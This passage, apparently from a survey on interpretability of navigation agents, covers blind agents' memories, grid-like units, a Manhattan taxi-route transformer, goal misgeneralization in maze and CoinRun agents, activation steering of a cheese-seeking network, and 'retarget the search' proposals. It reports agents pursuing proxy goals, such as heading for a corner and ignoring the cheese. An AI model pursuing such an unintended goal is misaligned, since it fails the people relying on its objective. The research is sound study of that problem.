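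The simulator does path integration for the agent, adding up its exact movements to compute its position without drift. The agent therefore only has to learn where the obstacles are.

In houses that were new to them, the agents reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of attempts. To measure efficiency, Wijmans and colleagues divided the length of the shortest path by the length of the path taken, and counted failures as zero. On this scale, an agent that reached the goal in the 5×5 maze in 10 moves instead of 8 would score 80 per cent. The blind agents averaged 62.9 per cent, compared with 83.0 for an agent that had a depth camera and was trained in more houses.

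The trained agents also did better than the Bug algorithm, a hand-written method that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it is past the obstacle. Even with an oracle to tell it which way to turn, the Bug algorithm scored only 46 per cent, although it always reached the goal. But it does not build a map, and a program that marked every collision on a grid and replanned with A* would be a stronger comparison. People could write such a program because the sensor reports the exact position.

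The agents have no collision sensor, but they can infer a collision if they try to move forward and their position hardly changes. A linear probe of the agents' memory detected with 98 per cent accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. A probe using only 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers reached 96 per cent. The agents spent most of their time close to a wall, apparently feeling their way along it. This strategy depended on training in a variety of houses. An agent that trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest paths there and never reached the goal in a new one.

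Wijmans and colleagues tested how far back the agents' memory goes by limiting it to the most recent observations. With only one observation, the agents almost never succeeded. Their performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average. This shows that the agents use old information, but it does not show what that information is.

To test for shortcuts, Wijmans and colleagues let one agent finish a trip, then copied its final memory into a second agent with the same architecture but separate training. The second agent made the same trip and scored 85.0 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first. It skipped the first agent's detours and rarely followed walls.

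This comparison overstates the value of the memory. Second agents that started with an empty memory scored roughly 72 per cent, well above the original agent and about 13 points below those with a transplant. A fair estimate of the memory's contribution is therefore 13 points. A memory from an untrained network that had travelled the same path was no better than an empty one, so the useful content depends on training. The transplant helped just as much on the return trip from the goal to the start, which is hard to explain if the memory holds only a list of moves.

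Wijmans and colleagues then trained another network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, restricted to the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by dividing the area where it overlapped the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average was 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for memories from an untrained network. The plans are far from exact, and some of their detail comes from what the drawing network itself had learned about houses. When an agent had followed one wall, for example, the network often added a parallel wall to complete a corridor.

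The agent also seems to forget its detours. Networks used to recover its past positions from its memory were less accurate on stretches where it had gone round in a loop. A*, by contrast, keeps its records even for squares in dead ends.

These results show that the memory contains information about the layout and that a network can learn to use it. They are weaker evidence of how the first agent uses it, because the second agent took the shortcuts, and it had practised with such memories. A more direct test would insert a wall into an agent's memory and check whether the same agent walks around it. Not every agent seems to need a map of this kind. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of a floor plan in the memories of agents with a depth camera. They suspect that sight allows easier solutions, and that the blind agents learned to map because they had so little other information.

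### Grid-like units and the dispute about them

The blind agents received their position as a set of numbers. Other researchers have studied what a network does when it must work out its position from its movements, which is called path integration, and some have compared the result with the brain. Mammals have neurons called grid cells, each of which fires when the animal is at any of many places arranged in a hexagonal lattice. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence that these cells carry out path integration. Grid cells come in groups called modules. The lattices within a module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another.

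A corridor of 12 squares, numbered 0 to 11, shows why this arrangement is useful. A network with one unit per square needs 12 units, but two modules can represent the same positions with seven. A module of three units represents the remainder after dividing the position by 3, and a module of four represents the remainder after dividing it by 4. On square 7, unit 1 is active in the first module and unit 3 in the second, and no other square activates this pair. A step to the right moves the activity one unit along in each module, wrapping round at the end, so square 8 activates units 2 and 0. The same update works everywhere in the corridor, whereas a code with an arbitrary set of active units for each square would need a separate rule for every step.

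In 2018, a team led by Andrea Banino of DeepMind and Caswell Barry of University College London reported in *Nature* that units similar to the brain's grid cells can arise in an artificial network. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells*, the team trained a network on path integration for a simulated agent in a small space, and some of the network's units became active in a roughly hexagonal pattern. The team then joined this network to a system that steered agents through virtual mazes. When the researchers removed a barrier, only the agents with grid units preferred the new shortcut. Francesco Savelli, a neuroscientist who co-wrote a commentary on the paper, found it very interesting that the cells appeared "without programming them".

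Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete argued in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) that the grid-like units in earlier networks had been programmed in, through design choices that earlier papers had not emphasised. They trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration in a simulated square 2.2 metres wide, varying the architecture, the training method and the format of the position output. Most of the networks learned to output their position to within 10 centimetres. Few developed grid-like units, even though a single unit above a threshold was enough to count and the search concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

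Whether networks developed grids depended on the output format. Networks trained to report Cartesian or polar coordinates did not develop them, and neither did networks in which each output unit had a preferred place and a target value that faded smoothly with distance from it. Grids appeared when the target also had a ring of suppression around the preferred place. Dorrell and Whittington explain that a target of this shape varies most strongly at one spatial scale, so training favours units that vary at the same scale. Requiring activations to be non-negative then favours hexagonal grids over square ones.

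The same choice determined the grid's spacing. When Schaeffer and colleagues widened the targets, the lattice widened too. Almost every network had only one spacing, whereas animals have several modules with different spacings. They also found that the code behind a series of papers used a different formula for the suppressive ring than the text gave, and that the published formula produced no grids. Of 1,086 runs with a more general version of that formula, one produced clear grids, but two repeats of that run with different random seeds did not.

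Banino and Barry's network used targets without the ring and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Schaeffer and colleagues report that grids did not appear with those targets once they removed dropout. They also cite an earlier critique that found the hexagons in Banino and Barry's network indistinguishable from smoothed noise.

The group that had introduced the ring replied, and the critics then published two more papers. In one of them, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) concluded that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. Dorrell and Whittington, reviewing the exchange, do not think the need for fine-tuning is fatal, because a brain could use the right settings. They consider the ring a more serious problem, because the hippocampal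 cells it is supposed to imitate fit the smooth target better.

The results also suggest that training on path integration, or tracking position from movement, matters more than critics claim. Models that encode position efficiently but do not track movement can produce hexagonal patterns, but these have two orientations 30 degrees apart, which researchers do not observe in animals. Adding path integration to the training aligns them. Several modules appear only in models that combine path integration with a requirement that a non-linear method can recover the position.

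The 11,000 networks learned to track position under nearly every choice of format, so that ability seems to come from the task rather than from the designers' choices. But the pattern in which they stored position depended heavily on what the designers asked them to output, even though nobody wrote the pattern into the weights. An agent that learns only from reward has no target for its position, so its designers don't influence the pattern in this way. The designers still choose the form of its observations, and Wijmans and colleagues leave open whether their blind agents contain grid-like units.

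### The taxi-route model

A blind agent builds up its record of a house during a single trip, but a network that trains in only one place can store the map of that place in its weights. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested for such a map in transformers trained on routes through Manhattan's network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example lists an origin, a destination and the turns between them, such as north or south-west. The model learns to predict the next turn and receives no reward.

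The researchers trained separate models on three kinds of route: shortest paths between real pick-up and drop-off points, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. All three models did very well by ordinary measures. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes were valid on new pairs of origin and destination, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time. A probe could identify the current intersection from the activations in more than 90 per cent of examples.

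Vafa and colleagues argue that correct next moves are weak evidence of an internal map. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, even though it keeps no record of the board.

One test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes to the same place. In the 5×5 maze, going right and then up from the start leads to (2,2), and so does going up and then right. After either route, the moves up, right, right are legal. A model that accepts them after only one of the routes is treating one position as two. On this test, where a perfect map scores 1, the shortest-path model scored 0.10, the model with altered street lengths 0.05 and the random-walk model 0.50.

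Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map implied by those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely. The share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99 per cent to 66 per cent when 1 per cent of turns were replaced, and to 6 per cent when 10 per cent were. The random-walk model was far more robust, producing valid routes 93 per cent of the time when half of its turns were replaced and 51 per cent when three quarters were. They concluded that all the models had incoherent maps.

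Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activations of the random-walk model and came to a different conclusion. They found a characteristic direction for each intersection by averaging the activations over many visits to it. They could then identify 99.6 per cent of intersections at least nine times out of ten by comparing the current activations with these directions.

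To find out whether the model uses these directions, they edited its representation of its position, a kind of direct intervention missing from the tests on blind agents. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the same goal but required different moves to reach it. While the model was at one, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the other's. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that was correct at the other intersection. When they added the direction of a random intersection instead, the model chose that move in 8 per cent of cases.

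The model also tracks its position by a form of path integration. It carries forward an estimate based on recent positions rather than recomputing its location from the full list of turns. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the past positions from the model's activations, their accuracy in reading the current position fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. When they left the last six past positions in place, accuracy was 91.7 per cent.

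Beckmann and colleagues attribute the strange map implied by the routes to superposition. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections with 1,600 activations, so the directions for different intersections overlap. If the signal for the true position becomes weak, the model can confuse it with another intersection and make a move that would be legal there. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so most such confusions still produce legal moves. Illegal moves were concentrated at positions where the model had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its goal, a combination that hardly ever arose in training. These positions made up only 5.4 per cent of the test but accounted for 57.4 per cent of the failures.

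When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. With detours at three quarters of turns, the success rate rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. The improvement supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the rides with detours still failed.

They applied the same measures to the other two models, with very different results.

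| Training routes | Intersections identified reliably | Intersections where the position edit usually works | Next intersection recovered from a position and a move | Typical error when steering by direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 25.8° |
| Shortest paths, altered street lengths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23.2° |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18.1° |

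The conclusion of Vafa and colleagues largely holds for the shortest-path models. Their probe found the position in more than 90 per cent of examples even for these models, but a model could reach that average by doing well at busy intersections. The table counts intersections instead of examples, and uses a different method to read them. The models may differ because of the amount of training as well as the type of route, since there were 91 million random walks and only 2.9 million shortest paths. Still, the model that was best at finding shortest paths had a poor map, so skill at finding them does not guarantee a good map.

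### From a map to a route

An agent can plan with a map only if it can also predict where each move leads, and it can represent its position accurately without predicting well. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied three types of agent that learn to predict the effects of their actions, on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. In most cases, probes recovered positions from the activations with little error. But when the agents received camera images and had to predict several steps ahead, their predictions for the cart and pole diverged from the true motion within 0.6 seconds. Some agents still earned high rewards. None of these tasks involved navigation, but the result suggests that finding an agent's position in its activations doesn't prove that the agent has a working model.

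The random-walk taxi model does better on this point, at least for single moves. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for an intersection and then gave the model a legal move, the direction for the correct next intersection grew most in 76.6 per cent of cases. They do not report that the model links such steps to compare routes. They found two simpler mechanisms, one that favours legal moves at the current intersection and another, which they call a goal compass, that favours moves towards the destination. Removing the compass left more than 99 per cent of moves legal but cut the success rate for the most distant goals from 94 to 23 per cent.

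Legal moves and a compass are not enough to solve the 5×5 maze. At (2,3) the compass points right, into the wall, and gives no reason to choose between up and down. If the agent goes up to (2,2), the goal is to the right and slightly below. The wall also blocks the way right from there, so the best remaining move is back down to (2,3). An agent that always took the best legal move would go back and forth forever. A* avoids this because it keeps a list of the squares it has yet to expand. Madani and colleagues observed the same weakness in one of their hand-written agents, which only ever reduced its distance to the food and got stuck in dead ends. The taxi model is somewhat less likely to get stuck because it learned from random walks and wanders a good deal, and Manhattan's street plan probably suits a compass better than a maze would.

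It is less clear how the shortest-path model finds its routes. Its map is poor and its compass is less accurate than the random-walk model's, yet 97 per cent of its routes on new pairs were optimal. It may have stored pieces of common routes, which would fit with the damage that a few detours do, but this is a guess. It is also unclear how the blind agents choose their moves. Their memories contain enough of the layout for another network to take shortcuts, but Wijmans and colleagues do not identify the computation that uses this information to choose between turning left and going straight on.

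## How a maze agent represents its goal, and how far that can be changed

A* stores its goal in a single variable. In the 5×5 maze, changing this variable from (5,3) to (1,5) is enough to send the route to the bottom-left corner. The taxi model also received its destination as an explicit input. An agent that sees only a picture of a maze has no such input, and during training only the reward indicates what it should head for.

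### An agent that heads for the wrong place

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network on a video game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The game generates new mazes automatically, and the network receives each one as a small colour image. In one version, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese to random places, the mouse still found its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

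This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but earns little reward because it acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or moves at random. The reward function was correct, since the mouse was rewarded for reaching the cheese. But going to the cheese and going to the corner required the same moves in every training maze, so both earned the same reward.

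Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent is heading for some goal, or that it is following a fixed set of responses with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low but the path is more probable under the first explanation. In a small grid world, this test gave the first explanation a probability of 99.99 per cent for an agent that walked reliably to the goal's old location, and 7 per cent for an agent that had memorised one route and acted randomly elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

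The reward also doesn't always determine which visual property the agent learns to pursue. In another version of the maze, the mouse learned to find a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

Even a single network can contain more than one wrong goal. The training method gives each network a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward. During training in the game CoinRun, the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end. The critic's estimate was highest at that wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

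More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze agent's behaviour was harder to change. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within increasingly large areas around the corner. As the area grew, the mouse found cheese elsewhere more often, but it continued to rely partly on location until the area was quite large.

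An agent can lose little reward in training and still fail badly later. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner gets an average reward at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may leave this behaviour in place. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

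Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training mazes by regret, which is the difference between the reward an agent obtains in a maze and the most it could have obtained there. If the agent goes to a particular place whether or not the cheese is there, regret is highest in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so training concentrates on those mazes. They prove that an agent within 0.01 of the lowest achievable worst-case regret loses at most 0.01 on any mixture of the available mazes. Existing methods only approximately minimize worst-case regret. In experiments, they reduced goal misgeneralization but did not always prevent it. The approach also requires designers to be able to generate mazes that expose the wrong goal and to reward the agent correctly in them.

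### What predicts the agent's choice

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks, varying the size of the area where the cheese could appear. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5×5 squares. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and it keeps no memory from one move to the next. It was trained on 100,000 mazes over 200 million moves.

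These mazes contain no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left. In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner are the same at first, then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They collected 5,239 runs in mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the 5×5 training area.

The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these runs, so this network did not simply learn to go to the corner. Going to the corner area would not have been enough in training, because the cheese could be on any free square there. In some mazes the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner, and ended up in a dead end nearby.

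Always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese would therefore be right 71.4 per cent of the time. A statistical model using three features of the maze was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The mouse was less likely to go to the cheese if:

- the cheese was far from the top-right corner in a straight line;
- the path from the decision square to the cheese was long;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was large.

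The distance from the corner mattered most. Dropping it reduced accuracy to 75.9 per cent, while dropping either of the other two features reduced accuracy only to about 82 per cent. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier blog post by Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), gives two examples. In one maze, the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and in another it would not make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner.

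Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even when they controlled for path distance. This is surprising because discounting depends only on the number of moves, so it treats cheese just behind a wall the same as cheese at the far end of a straight corridor if the paths are equally long. They suggest that seeing cheese nearby makes the network more likely to pursue it.

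The evidence for this is weaker than for the other two features. The two distances from the decision square are closely correlated (0.89), so their effects are hard to separate. The paper reports that the effect of straight-line distance always had the same sign, but its tables give opposite signs in the three-feature and six-feature models. Across 13 of the 15 networks, including this one, the three-feature model showed the expected effect in nine, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. Mini and colleagues are more cautious about straight-line distance than about path distance, though they suspect that both influence the choice.

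### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

If the network pursues the cheese, some of its activations should record where the cheese is. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around, looked at each channel, and found eleven in which a patch of high activation moved with the cheese. Channel 55, for example, is positive around the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere.

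To test whether these channels affect behaviour only through the location of the cheese, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze. If the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, the mouse should behave as before, even though the walls are different. If the cheese is in a different place, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in the other maze.

The result partly matched the prediction. Across 200 mazes, activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable move at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore carry some information besides the cheese's location.

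A second measurement, the change in move probabilities averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, gave a less distinct result. The change was 1.26 per cent when the cheese was in a random location and 0.88 per cent when it was in the same place. For eleven other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. The cheese's location mattered only for the chosen channels, but swapping them had a noticeable effect even when the location stayed the same. The average also gives no extra weight to the few squares where a different move changes where the mouse ends up.

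The replacement often failed when the borrowed activations corresponded to cheese far from the usual route to the corner. When they corresponded to cheese in the bottom right, the mouse mostly went to the top right, as it also tends to do when real cheese is far away.

### Setting one activation by hand

Mini and colleagues next tried to create a false cheese signal. They picked a place in the maze, found the corresponding position in channel 55 and set that one activation to +5.5, leaving the other 32,767 unchanged. The mouse often went to the chosen place and ignored the real cheese.

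To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and tried every open square as a target. For each target, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path. In 13×13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, using a smaller value in each.

These figures are probabilities per move, not the share of attempts that succeed. If each move on a ten-move path had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would make all ten in a row less than 3 per cent of the time, although it could still arrive after pausing or turning back. In a comment on the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that the edit would work about half the time for targets in the top left of the largest mazes and 14 per cent of the time for those in the bottom right, but had not measured this.

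The edit worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. Later measurements in the paper showed that success also fell as mazes grew, although the blog post had suggested that larger mazes were easier to steer in. The researchers chose the edit's strength partly by trial and error on a single maze.

Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also detects and pursues cheese in ways they did not find. The eleven channels also differ in their effects. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affected only certain parts of the maze.

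### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Another approach is to compute the edit from the network's own activations. Mini and colleagues ran the network twice on the same maze, once with cheese and once without, with the mouse at the start both times. The difference between the two sets of activations, across all 128 channels, is the "cheese vector". They subtracted this vector from the activations at every step as the mouse moved through the maze.

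At the starting square, subtracting the vector restores the activations for a maze without cheese. Elsewhere the effect is harder to predict, because the mouse's position also changes the activations. In 100 mazes, the subtraction substantially reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. The paper plots this reduction but gives no percentage. Random changes of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the effect is not just general damage.

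Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese. This would make sense if the vector controls whether the network detects cheese at a given place, since a second signal adds little when the cheese is already visible. It would also explain why the vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of where it was in the original maze, and why subtracting the vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. In a few mazes, subtracting it did not have that effect, so the explanation is incomplete.

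Turner, who supervised the project, looked for a vector that would attract the mouse more strongly to the top-right corner. Grietzer had noticed that this attraction was stronger when a path led all the way into the corner. Turner therefore opened such a path in a maze and subtracted the original maze's activations from those for the altered one. Adding the resulting "top-right vector" made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, even in some mazes where it had previously stopped in a dead end nearby.

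This vector also had limits:

- Subtracting it did not make the mouse avoid the corner.
- It usually had less effect in small mazes, and in one it had none.
- At 20 times its normal strength, the mouse tended to move down and left instead.
- A vector from one maze often worked in another, but one from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger one.

Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector combined the two effects, which surprised the researchers. Turner could not explain why each vector worked in only one direction. He found that the cheese-vector method worked in nearly all of the 15 networks. The network trained with the cheese always in the same corner square had no cheese-seeking to remove.

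### A goal or a belief about the cheese

The blog post calls the circuits around these channels part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter objected that channel 55 might instead encode a belief about where the cheese is. If someone moves the cheese, an agent's belief about its location should change, while its desire for cheese stays the same.

An edit that puts a false signal in channel 55 could send the mouse to an empty square without changing what it seeks. Similarly, a courier given a false address will go to the wrong house but still wants to deliver the parcel.

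One reply from the researchers was that several channels encode the location of the cheese but seem to trigger pursuit under slightly different conditions. Each channel would then feed its own cheese-seeking circuit, not just duplicate the information in the others. The differences between channels 42 and 55 fit this idea, although according to the post, nobody yet understood how the later layers used either channel.

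A second reply questioned the distinction, arguing that any motivation must consist of simpler operations that are not themselves motivations. The researchers use "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the part of the computation that draws the mouse towards a target, which normally moves with the cheese. Changing the target therefore counts as changing the motivation.

The commenter accepted that motivation must reduce to simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. Such an agent might make complicated plans, and it would be hard to know which false belief would lead it to, say, put the red balls in the blue basket. The researchers agreed that this kind of retargeting was not very practical for advanced AI, and were more interested in how training shapes goals.

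The evidence favours the commenter's reading of the cheese vector, since subtracting it often has the same effect as hiding the cheese. What the top-right vector changes is less clear. Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of going to the corner, but it could also make the network respond as if it saw an open path there.

### Where the misgeneralization arises

Later work on the same network examined the last convolutional layer, close to the final choice of move. Several channels there seem to indicate which way the mouse should move. For example, one has high activations when the mouse should go up, and another when it should go right.

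Strong activity in the "right" channel reliably indicates the way to the cheese when the cheese is in the 5×5 training area. At sampled decision squares where the channel was strongly active, going right led to the cheese 98 per cent of the time. When the cheese was elsewhere, going right led to the cheese only 33 per cent of the time and to the corner 67 per cent of the time. The mouse went right in 98 per cent of cases in both conditions. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese when it is in the training area.

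The final layers thus seem to follow the recommendation as they did in training, but it now often points to the corner. This narrows down where the error occurs but doesn't explain why the earlier layers activate these channels on the way to the corner.

The "up" channel affects the mouse's behaviour. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, setting the channel to zero raised the share of runs in which the mouse found the cheese from 40 to 52 per cent. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so it seldom needs to go up in these mazes. It would need the signal in many others, so setting the channel to zero is not a general fix. The information is also spread over many channels. In one test maze, the mouse would still have gone to the cheese with 16 of the most important channels set to zero.

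### An agent with several goals

The mouse has to find only one kind of object. In Heist, a game from the same collection, the agent needs a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks that protect a gem. Langosco and colleagues used an altered version in which the agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys. After training with few keys and many chests, it went out of its way to collect every key even when half of them were useless.

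In more recent work, researchers trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, on the standard game and examined how it switches from one target to the next. They put each of the four objects in turn at the same spot in a simple maze. The same channels responded to every object in almost the same pattern, but at a different overall level for each. In two of the later convolutional layers, the average correlations between the patterns were 0.96 and 0.93. The researchers had expected different channels to respond to different objects, as the cheese channels had responded to cheese.

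This suggested adding the same number to every activation in a layer, a very crude intervention. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, the agent could go directly to any object, but it went to the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer made it choose the green key 94 per cent of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52 per cent of the time.

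The researchers attribute the shift towards the green key to a mechanism they call spatial gating. Early in the game, some channels have strongly negative activations in the parts of the maze where the agent still has something to do. Each time the agent collects an object, the activations around that object rise towards zero. In one game, a channel's average activation rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 near the end. Adding a constant therefore makes the activations resemble those of a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. The effect of subtracting a constant remains unexplained.

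A more targeted test supports the explanation. The researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, which should mark them as finished. The agent went to the fourth arm every time. When the researchers moved the objects around, the agent still avoided the arms with zeroed activations, whatever they contained. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect.

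No channel in these later layers was reserved for one target, although some channels in the first layer detected particular objects. Superposition could have hidden more specialised features, so the researchers also trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks designed to separate overlapping features. They found the same shared patterns.

Searching only for a "green key channel" would not have revealed how this network selects a target. Having several goals may explain why it differs from the cheese network, but the two networks also differed in architecture and training. Most of the results come from one saved version of one network, and the effect of a given constant was hard to predict.

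### Retargeting the search

Wentworth, who argued that labels make logical models look more interpretable than they are, also proposes a way to control what an AI system pursues, which he calls "Just Retarget the Search". In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he suggests finding the system's internal search process and its internal concept of what people want it to pursue, then making that concept the goal of the search.

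Wentworth's retargeting proposal assumes that the system has an internal concept that matches the intended goal well enough, and that it contains a general search process that can accept different goals. If both assumptions hold, people could set the goal directly and would not have to worry that training had instilled the wrong one, though they would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous, and he expects that people would have to repeat the retargeting during training.

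A commenter doubted the second assumption. He argued that search takes a lot of computation, so training should favour shortcuts that suit the system's usual goal. Even if the system used A*, he said, people would have to replace the heuristic as well as the goal.

Suppose a programmer saves time by storing h for every square of the 5×5 maze in a table, based on the goal at (5,3). Someone later moves the goal to (1,5), only two moves from the start, without updating the table. A* still finds the two-move route, but only after expanding all 21 other open squares, because the old estimates direct the search to the right. With the correct estimates, it would expand just two squares before the goal. The old table is also not admissible for the new goal, so A* loses its general guarantee of finding a shortest route.

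Wentworth replied that a system can generate heuristics automatically by ignoring some of the constraints. Ignoring the walls of a maze, for example, gives a straight-line distance that works for any start and goal. He expects a capable system to use search on many subproblems, and so to need a search procedure that accepts different goals. Retargeting would change only the outermost goal and leave the system free to set its own subgoals. Another commenter pointed to chess programs, whose speed depends on knowledge about winning. If the goal became keeping as many pawns as possible, much of that knowledge, including tables of solved endgames, would be useless.

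The cheese experiments give the proposal limited support. They show that people can find an internal signal for a target, change it by hand, and have the rest of the network guide the mouse to a new place. This is easiest when the target is as simple as a location, which the network has to pick out of the image anyway. A goal such as following a user's intentions would be a much harder test of the first assumption.

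They offer almost no evidence for the second. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work does not show that a network has learned its own optimisation process, and Mini and colleagues did not identify a search. The mouse might follow directions that the convolutional layers compute without comparing routes. The edits also worked best near the path to the top-right corner, as one might expect if the network's route-finding had adapted to its training goal. But the mouse's tendency to head for the corner could produce the same pattern by competing with the edit, even if the network contained a general search.

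To find out whether a network searches, researchers need to look for representations of candidate future moves as well as of its target. Sokoban suits this better than the cheese maze because a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

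## Evidence that a Sokoban agent plans its moves

In Sokoban, the player moves one square at a time through a warehouse and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. Deciding whether an arbitrary level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size.

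The small level below has one agent (A), two boxes (B) and two targets (T).

```
        x=1   2   3   4   5   6   7
y=1      .    .   .   #   #   #   #
y=2      .    A   B   T   .   B   T
y=3      .    .   .   #   #   #   #
y=4      .    .   .   #   #   #   #
```

Pushing the nearer box right puts it on a target immediately but blocks the corridor, so the agent can never get the far box onto its target. Pushing the nearer box up pins it against the top edge. To solve the level, the agent has to push the nearer box down, walk into the corridor, push the far box onto its target, come back, and return the nearer box to the middle row before pushing it right. This takes 17 moves, and the first push determines whether the level can still be solved.

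### The network and its use of extra time

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the type of network that later researchers examined. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory has the shape of the board and whose calculations are convolutions. The Sokoban networks mentioned earlier are DRC(3,3) networks, which run three such layers three times before each move. Each run through the layers is called a tick. The network also computes the average and maximum of each channel and passes them to every square, so some information can cross the board faster than the convolution kernels alone could carry it.

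The design includes neither the rules of Sokoban nor a search procedure. The agent learns from a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, −1 for each box it pushes off one, and a small penalty for every move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 per cent of new levels. An agent with a learned model of the game solved 84 per cent, and a network whose structure imitates a planning algorithm solved 56 per cent.

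Guez and colleagues at DeepMind judged planning by behaviour alone. They expected a planning agent to cope with new situations, learn from relatively few examples and do better with more time to compute. DRC(3,3) trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven, compared with 18.5 per cent for a version with one layer and one tick. After training on just 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while the smaller version did 33.5 points worse.

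To test whether extra computing time helped, Guez and colleagues made the trained agent stand still for up to ten moves at the start of a level, so that the network kept running while the board stayed the same. This raised the success rate on levels of medium difficulty by about 5 per cent. An ordinary LSTM without a grid-shaped memory did not improve.

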